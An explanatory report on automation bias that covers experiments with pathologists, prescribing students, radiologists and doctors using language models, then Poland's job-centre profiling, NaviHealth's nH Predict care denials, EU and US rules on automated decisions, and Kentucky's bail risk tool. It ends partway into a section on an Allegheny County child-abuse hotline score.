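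Each specialist judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI, a working cell-detection program, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, because most of them came from different collections than its training data.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
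|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Harmful switches, out of 280 assisted estimates | 19 | 19 |
| Average error in the harmful switches, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The researchers counted a switch whenever a specialist who had been on one side of the 25% line when working alone moved to the AI's side. Of the 67 switches, 29 were for the better and 38 for the worse, and the researchers treat the 38 as automation bias. Estimates still became more accurate on average, because an AI can correct many estimates that are too far from the line for the correction to change the decision.

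Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the true rate under the countdown could be anything from about half to almost double the rate without it. The errors were larger under the countdown, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but they had too few cases for a formal test. Judging by the spread they report, a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

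No pathologist in the experiment judged the images twice without the AI. Tumour percentages are hard to estimate, so a pathologist who looks again after two weeks will sometimes give an answer on the other side of the threshold even without advice. Some of the 67 switches, good and bad, probably had nothing to do with the AI's advice.

The researchers acknowledge that the countdown also differs from the pressure pathologists feel at work. In a hospital, the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist with a long queue can examine some cases closely and accept the tool's advice on others with little scrutiny, and that is how advice becomes a default rule. The countdown reduced the time for every image but gave participants no reason to skip examining any of them, because they could not use time saved on one image for another.

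### Drawn towards the AI's number

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, examines anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Automation bias, as this group measures it, is either present or absent in each case, and it is present when a specialist was right alone but wrong with the AI. Anchoring varies in degree and can affect even people who reject the advice.

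Suppose a pathologist working alone estimates 20%. The AI's figure is 40%, which she thinks is too high, and she settles on 30%. Psychologists measure how far she moved with the weight of advice, where I is her initial estimate, A the advice and F her final estimate:

w = (F − I) / (A − I) = (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If the true figure is 20%, her estimate has also crossed the 25% line, so the researchers would count her answer as a harmful switch even though she never accepted the AI's number. Anchoring and automation bias therefore overlap in practice, and the researchers treat the first as one facet of the second.

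When the researchers modelled the final estimates as a weighted mix, the specialist's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. In a separate test, a similar measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. This small effect is the experiment's strongest evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on advice.

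A weight of 0.44 may not be a bias. In the classic demonstrations of anchoring the number is irrelevant, whereas the AI's estimate carries real information. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research that puts the sensible weight for independent, well-meant advice at around one half, and notes that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards the advice. The specialists also told good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. They would have done better to ignore the estimates that were further away, but they couldn't know for certain which those were.

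The missing control group matters here too. If a pathologist badly misjudges an image and judges it again two weeks later with the AI hidden, her second estimate will probably be closer to the truth, and therefore closer to that of any reasonably accurate AI. In the model, that shift would count as an effect of advice she never saw. So the true effect of the AI's estimate is probably weaker than 0.44, but measuring the difference would require a group that judged the images twice without AI.

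### Longer lists of medicines

Lyell and colleagues varied a different kind of load in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. For each of nine invented patients, 120 medical students prescribed from a list of medicines that included one dangerous to that patient. The simpler cases had three medicines and six pieces of information that might interact, and the complex ones had eight medicines and seventeen pieces of information. In some of the simpler cases, the program interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose before continuing.

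The students sometimes worked without alerts, sometimes with correct ones, and sometimes with an alert that flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. In the simpler cases, 46% of students prescribed the dangerous medicine without alerts, 8% when the alerts were correct and 79% when they were wrong. Without alerts, 3% left out the safe medicine, compared with 69% when an alert wrongly flagged it. The researchers had warned all the students that the alerts were occasionally mistaken and told them to always check the drug reference.

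Neither case complexity nor interruptions made a significant difference to these errors. In the complex cases with wrong alerts, 75% of students prescribed the dangerous medicine and 64% dropped the safe one. Both rates were slightly lower than in the simpler cases, but the differences could have been due to chance.

Lyell and colleagues give reasons to treat this result with caution. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine about as often in the simpler cases (46%) as in the complex ones (48%), so the extra information may not have made the task hard enough. With nearly four students in five already going wrong, there was also little room for load to raise the figure. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen during interruptions, so they were easy to resume, and students had no time limit.

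*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same students, used computer logs to measure how long they spent reading drug references, and found an effect that the error rates do not show. Among students who opened any references, the share of their time spent reading them fell from 34% in the simpler cases to 20% in the complex ones. A typical simpler case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and a typical complex one 5 minutes 25 seconds, so reading time per medicine fell from roughly 18 seconds to 8. The proportion of students who opened the one reference that would have exposed the error did not change significantly.

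The alerts also reduced checking. Students spent 34% of their time on references when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. With wrong alerts, 46% of students opened the dangerous medicine's reference but still missed the medicine, as did 35% of students with no alerts. Much of the "looking-but-not-seeing" that *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports would therefore have happened without any automation. The students were inexperienced, and some may have read the warning without understanding that it applied to their patient.

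Another analysis of the experiment found that students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced less mental load than those who caught it. Mental load depends on how much effort a person puts in, as well as how difficult the task is. A student who opens three references and compares them with the patient's history is working harder than one who accepts the screen, and will report more load. Studies that measure how taxed people feel can therefore reach the opposite conclusion about load and errors from studies that give people more to do.

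### How much experience protects

The best-known medical experiment on automation bias tested expertise instead of load. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results.

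| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. However, each gap is measured against scans with correct advice, so it combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a hospital would presumably stop using a product with that error rate.

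AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share of cancers they caught fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time. These results suggest that an AI's all-clear can lead radiologists to look elsewhere even when the evidence is in front of them.

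Experience had a similar but weaker effect among the pathologists. Their reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between the newest and the most senior. Only two participants were in the lowest band. Pathologists who had been confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues point out that senior staff who discount advice will discount good advice too.

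Experience does not always protect people from relying too much on automation. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Experienced people know more about the task, but they may also trust their equipment more after years in which it nearly always worked.

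### Wrong advice from a language model

The aids in these experiments produced a number, a category or an alert. A language model adds a fluent argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that a confident tone will make an answer seem more reliable than it is, although none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong advice from a model affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning. They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI, into two groups and gave both groups a model's advice on six written cases. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the group given sound advice.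 Training in AI evidently did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped because it had no untrained group.

This trial, like the mammogram study, compared wrong advice with right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a study that included a comparison with no advice. In that simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level. According to the review, showing the reasons behind an AI's answer does not reliably solve the problem and sometimes makes people trust wrong recommendations more. This is a concern with language models because they can produce reasons for almost any answer.

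### When doctors rely too little

Doctors also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors who could consult it must have either failed to ask the right question or received a better answer than their own and not used it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4, in which the doctors received information about the patient in stages, found a modest improvement.

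*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, though both came largely from the same image. A misleading shadow could fool both, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than the radiologists assumed. A radiologist who reasons this way can give the AI too little weight in general and still be too reassured when it makes the same mistake she does.

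Reliance can also help when an organisation plans for it and measures the results. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI scored each scan for risk, and one radiologist read most scans while two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas. The AI-supported screening cut readings by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the standard screening.

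A system that steers attention away from some scans could still miss the cancers in them. To check for this, the trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include those that screening missed. Its latest results, published in 2026, show 1.55 per thousand women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the new method was no worse. The trial measured the number of readings, not the time they took, and did not isolate how often individual radiologists deferred to the AI. It does show that a hospital can make a tool's ranking the rule for dividing doctors' attention without leaving patients worse off, provided that someone later counts the missed cases.

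### What load changes, and why the findings conflict

Time pressure and heavier workloads affected how people checked advice more clearly than how often they followed wrong advice. Pathologists in a hurry gave the AI a little more weight, and students with longer lists spent less time on each medicine, but neither group followed bad advice detectably more often. Students with no time limit still accepted most of the wrong alerts, so removing overload would not eliminate automation bias.

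None of these experiments tested real overload, in which some advice goes unchecked however sceptical the doctor is. Every pathologist had time to look at every image at least briefly, and every student could have opened every reference. An experiment would come closer to a pathologist's working day if it replaced the countdown with a hundred images and half an hour to use as the pathologist chose.

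The findings look more contradictory than they are because researchers count different things. Suppose a doctor makes 100 decisions with advice from an AI, and the advice is wrong in 30. She would have been right without it in 20 of those 30, but in 7 of the 20 she follows the wrong advice. Her rate of automation bias is 7% if we divide by all her decisions, as the pathology study does, but 35% if we divide by the 20 cases she would have got right without the AI. If she also gets the other 10 wrong, as she would have without the AI, she is wrong in 17 of the 30 cases with bad advice, or 57%. The 79% of students who missed the dangerous medicine is this last kind of rate, which includes errors they would have made anyway. Nearly half of the students missed it without any alerts, so the wrong alerts account for about 33 percentage points.

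The work of checking also varies. The pathologist checks the AI's figure by looking at the image beside it, while the student has to leave the prescription, open a reference and work out whether it applies. In ordinary practice, checking can take more skill than the doctor has. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting. The tracing that contradicted the diagnosis was on the same sheet, but only someone skilled enough at reading it could have recognized the error.

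## Welfare offices and insurers that made the score binding

Employees often take a risk when they disagree with a tool, unlike the doctors and students in those experiments, who risked nothing. An employer can demand reasons for every departure from the tool's advice, or judge staff by how closely their decisions match it. Job centres in Poland and a company managing care for American insurers both introduced their tools as advisory. Many of the staff doubted the tools' output but usually followed it anyway, so misplaced trust explains little of what they did.

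### Poland's three profiles

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software that sorted every unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles. The centres had too little money to help everyone, and the labour ministry wanted to direct help to where it would do the most good. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the software used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight, including age, gender, disability and time out of work, came from the registration record, and a clerk collected the other 16 in an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick each answer from a list. "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?" had 22 possible answers, and the clerk could record only one, even for a man with both a sick parent and no bus to town.

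Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person would be harder to employ. The software added the points into two totals, one for distance from the labour market and one for readiness to enter it, then weighted them and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. The shares in the table come from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
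|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work fairly soon | Job placement, plus some extras such as training vouchers or money to start a business | 2% |
| II | People who lacked skills or education but seemed promising | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs, with penalties for not cooperating | 65% |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | Very little in practice | 33% |

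Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, write that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. The profiles reflected the budget as well as people's needs. The ministry had adjusted the formula on trial data so that about 60% of people would land in profile II and 20% in each of the others, but in use profile I was far smaller than that.

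Officially, the clerk could accept the profile the software proposed or choose another, but she had to justify her decision only if she changed it. Clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 profiles according to early statistics, and below 4% according to later research. AlgorithmWatch reported that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case, and that they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

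Agreement with the software does not convincingly explain why clerks made so few changes. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These were the centres' views of the system, and individual clerks may still have agreed with particular profiles. But people who think a tool is useless would normally reject its advice more than once in a hundred cases if doing so had no consequences for them.

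The override rate also misses some of the resistance. Clerks sometimes chose interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted. A clerk who thought a woman should get training could select a different "main obstacle" for her and accept the resulting profile, which required no justification and was not counted as an override. Many offices treated the computer's answer as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how well clerks oversaw the system, and criticised earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking.

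The system ended because of a flaw in its legal basis. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to make the ministry release the questions and scoring rules. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner then took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool could use. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. With a better-drafted statute, the ministry could have kept the software, and clerks could have remained reluctant to change its results.

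### A predicted stay becomes a target

In the United States, NaviHealth went further and measured its staff against a tool's predictions. It managed patients' care after hospital stays for insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, compared a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients, then estimated how long the patient would need care and their discharge date. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former employees to trace how staff came to treat that date as a deadline.

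In June 2019, an automated tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure in concluding that she no longer qualified for coverage. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

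UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020. Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers then began to challenge requests to keep patients past the predicted date and to ask whether staff who repeatedly made such requests needed retraining. NaviHealth told its case managers, mostly therapists and nurses who followed patients through their recovery, to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the predicted day. In 2022, it set them a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%.

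The target applied to patients as a group. If the software allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. When predictions are right on average, long and short stays reliably cancel out only across a large number of patients. Suppose the average prediction is 17 days and actual stays typically differ from it by about eight. One case manager had 27 patients at a time, which would mean about 48 a month. Even if the predictions were right on average and every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, chance alone would put her over the 1% margin in about 44% of months. For a company with 10,000 patients, the chance of exceeding the margin is less than 2%.

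It therefore matters a lot whether NaviHealth applied the target to individuals. A spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not judge employees on it alone. Former case managers said that supervisors held them to it personally. A staff presentation among the documents gives them some support, since it showed month by month how case managers were doing against the 1% target.

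A case manager who was over the margin could get back under it only if patients left sooner. The nursing-home association LeadingAge described a patient for whom the software predicted a stay of 13.2 days but who needed another 16 days of intravenous medicine. A 1% margin would allow 16 extra days only across 1,600 predicted days, or about 94 patients at 17 days each. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", which included patients who soon had to go back to hospital. If early departures offset late ones in the total, as the reporters' description implies, a patient who returned to hospital on day 5 of a predicted 17 would have improved the case manager's figures by 12 days.

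Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case doesn't show how much the target alone mattered. Another case manager immediately doubted the software's figure of a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. That manager had 27 patients, a number that had grown to 40 during one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

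A physician had to approve every denial, which provided a second check. But employees complained in 2021 that physicians were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against the case managers' recommendations. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case. If the employees were right, the case managers may have been the only ones who read the file, and unlike the physicians, they had little freedom to depart from the prediction.

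UnitedHealth has consistently denied that nH Predict makes decisions. It said NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so, and that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. There is also a case for the tool. Nursing homes used to make money by keeping patients too long, most patients would rather be at home, and several former employees found the predictions useful. A 2022 paper by executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that ran NaviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. But that figure does not separate unnecessary days from days that patients needed. NaviHealth had published no study of how accurate its predictions were, and comparing them with actual stays would prove little, because most patients leave at about the time the insurer stops paying, even when that date was set by the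 prediction.

### What appeals revealed

Many patients appealed. Across all Medicare Advantage plans, expedited appeals against ending rehabilitation care rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, partly because more people had joined the plans. Federal records showed that insurers or outside adjudicators eventually reversed most denials of nursing-home care. Insurers could have used those reversals to find out where the predictions were going wrong.

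According to former staff, NaviHealth treated appeals mainly as a cost. One supervisor showed case managers how many days appeals had added to patients' stays, and Lynch said her own supervisor told her she had a high number of appeals. Another former case manager said she was ordered to request new records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that a new review could begin, and that the new review almost always led to another denial. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 but lost a third a few days later. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said that repeated denials can be justified, for instance once the patient's home has a ramp, and that it sometimes disagreed with the adjudicator.

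Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it knew its algorithm had "a 90% error rate", as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports. They base that figure on how often denials are reversed on appeal, which doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. If patients contested 100 of 1,000 denials and won 90, between 9% and 99% of all the denials could be wrong, depending on how many of the 900 uncontested ones were correct. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, and a wrong denial could be the physician's mistake rather than the software's.

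The court has dismissed most of the claims. Those that remain depend on whether the insurer kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The patients argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for the review they had paid for. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its claims process and treated employee incentives as relevant, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. So the court may eventually have to decide whether a physician who signs a denial has made the coverage decision.

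UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to request certification and lists 6 December 2027 as the approximate date the case will be ready for trial. Those dates may slip, since the District Court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September extended one deadline and invited proposals for moving others.

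### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result.

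SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

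The court disagreed, reasoning that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. Producing the score is therefore an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges pointed out that otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

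Under the judgment, a scoring company in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores, but only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises the practice with suitable safeguards. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce their result.

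This rule covers advisory scores that become binding in practice, because it depends on how the recipient uses a score, not on whose name is on the refusal letter. It would be a problem for an organisation whose staff change fewer than one result in a hundred. But a low override rate doesn't prove that staff draw strongly on a score, since they might have reached the same conclusions without it. An organisation could test this by hiding the score for a random sample of files. If reviewers refuse 99% of low-scoring applicants when they can see the score and 70% when they can't, the score accounts for 29 percentage points of the refusal rate. The court did not require such a test or set a percentage for "strongly".

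Where consent or a contract permits an automated decision, the GDPR gives the person the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. This remedy is weaker than the test, because a new reviewer who sees the same score and has the same target to meet may only confirm the first decision.

### A law that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, evaluating creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance.

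These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 would have done little to help the Polish clerks. They could already reverse the software's output, and many knew it was unreliable, but they lacked time and some assurance that reversing it would not get them into trouble. Even where automation bias is the problem, making people aware of it helps only partly, as Skitka found when she taught students about it. The Polish software might not qualify as AI, because officials had fixed the points for every answer and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only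 carry out rules written entirely by people.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A court could reasonably decide that an official has no real authority to override a score if her supervisor penalises her for doing so. It might also read "support" to include enough time to examine a case. But neither reading is explicit in the Act, and the Act does not forbid employers from rating staff by how often they agree with the system.

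### Human review of care denials in the United States

American rules on care denials mostly require a qualified person to take part in the decision. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that such rules can treat a person's presence as equivalent to their judgement. He writes that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for employees to rely on the system.

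The federal agency that runs Medicare tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage from January 2024, requiring insurers to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but that "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending care, and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. The word "alone" still lets insurers rely heavily on the prediction, because NaviHealth could say that a physician had approved every denial even when it had a 1% target. The duty to reassess the patient is stronger, because an auditor could compare the medical record with the reasons for a denial and find cases in which the patient's condition had not changed.

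States have also written their own rules. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny care on grounds of medical necessity and leaves that decision to a physician or another qualified professional. Any tool an insurer uses in its reviews must consider the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups. This requirement addresses a weakness of tools like nH Predict, which base their predictions on what happened to similar people.

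Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must review each case individually before the insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An insurer that had doctors approve denials in batches without opening the files would clearly break this law. A violation would be harder to prove if a doctor spent a minute on the file and then accepted the recommendation, because the law sets no minimum review time and the word "solely" allows heavy reliance. Proving that the doctors' judgement was not independent would require records of how long reviews took or how often doctors departed from the recommendation.

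Neither state law would have helped most of the patients in the NaviHealth case, because federal law overrides nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The state laws and the federal rule also don't prohibit the kind of target NaviHealth set. An insurer could have a physician reassess every patient, as the rules require, and still discipline case managers whose patients stay longer than the software predicted.

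## Judges and child-welfare screeners who overrode the score

Judges in Kentucky had more freedom to disagree with a tool than the clerks and case managers who worked with profiles and predicted stays. From 2011, most of their bail decisions came with a tool's recommendation, which they rejected about half the time, whereas Polish clerks changed at most a few profiles in a hundred. Screeners at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania also overrode scores fairly often, and more often when the scores were wrong. Advice therefore does not always become a rule, though it is harder to tell whether overriding it helped.

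### Kentucky's bail reform

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant and describes the case to a judge over the phone. The judge sets bail within a few minutes. From March 2011 to mid-2013, the employee also scored each defendant on a twelve-question checklist and told the judge the resulting risk level, but not the points. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist. A pending case added 7 points, while an earlier failure to appear in court, earlier misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. One felony conviction raised that score to 14, which counted as high risk.

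In June 2011 a new state law required the conversation to include the risk level. It also recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases fell into those two levels, but judges had been granting release without money bail in less than a third of them. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Stevenson wrote in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that there was "virtually no evidence" on how such tools affected jailing, crime or racial disparities, and studied Kentucky to provide some. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. The initial change affected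 jailing less than it affected bail, because some defendants can pay bail and go home.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and raised the share released this way by about 15 percentage points, from 31% to 46%. These figures imply that judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly half of these cases, by demanding money or refusing release. They could do so by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

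Kentucky's judges followed the recommendation less over time, unlike the licensing official, who gradually stopped checking it as often. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the tools' effects depend crucially on how judges use them.

### Following advice for cover

Although judges often rejected the recommendation, it changed many of their decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, wanted to know why. Most judges had been hearing the risk levels before the law, so the recommendation told them little new about the defendant. If advice affects judges only by informing them, adding the recommendation should have changed almost nothing.

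Before the law, however, judges and court staff did not have to discuss the risk level. Albright estimated how often they had used it by comparing defendants just above and below the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. After the law, the milder label raised release without money bail by 9.9 percentage points. That effect was only 2 percentage points larger than before the law, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. She then compared defendants at the cutoff between scores of 13 and 14, where the recommendation stops. After accounting for cases in which the level was new information, she found that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail there by 30 to 40%, or at most 6.2 percentage points on a base of 16%.

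A simpler comparison supports her. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a "low risk" label could hardly have surprised the judge in those cases.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she jails someone who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody can. Let p be the chance that a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, and B the cost to the judge of the blame. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and J the cost she attaches to jailing someone. In Albright's model, she demands money when

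p·B > q·J

Suppose p is 20%, B is 10, q is 50% and J is 3. The judge's expected loss is 2 if she releases the defendant and 1.5 if she demands money bail, so she demands bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release and so takes 30% of the blame if things go wrong. B falls to 7 and her expected loss from release falls to 1.4, so she releases the defendant, even though her opinions of him and of the tool have not changed.

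This motive differs from saving effort. A clearer file might help an official who leaves the file unread to save effort, but the judge in the example has weighed everything, so better information about the tool's errors would not necessarily change her decision. She would also face more blame for releasing someone if the tool had recommended detention, since critics could say she had ignored a warning. Albright cites a Milwaukee case in which a defendant committed a lethal crime after a low bail decision. The prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the decision was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

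The evidence for cover is indirect, though. Albright's model includes only one alternative explanation, that recommendations convey information. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing. Cover also does not readily explain why practice drifted back by 2016, unless judges came to feel that the legislature no longer protected them. Kentucky replaced its checklist in 2013, so the drift may have had other causes.

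### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The Kentucky evidence shows that people will reject advice, but not whether the advice they reject is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave researchers a rare chance to test this. Screeners at the county's hotline decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from its records on the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the program labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. The screener could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

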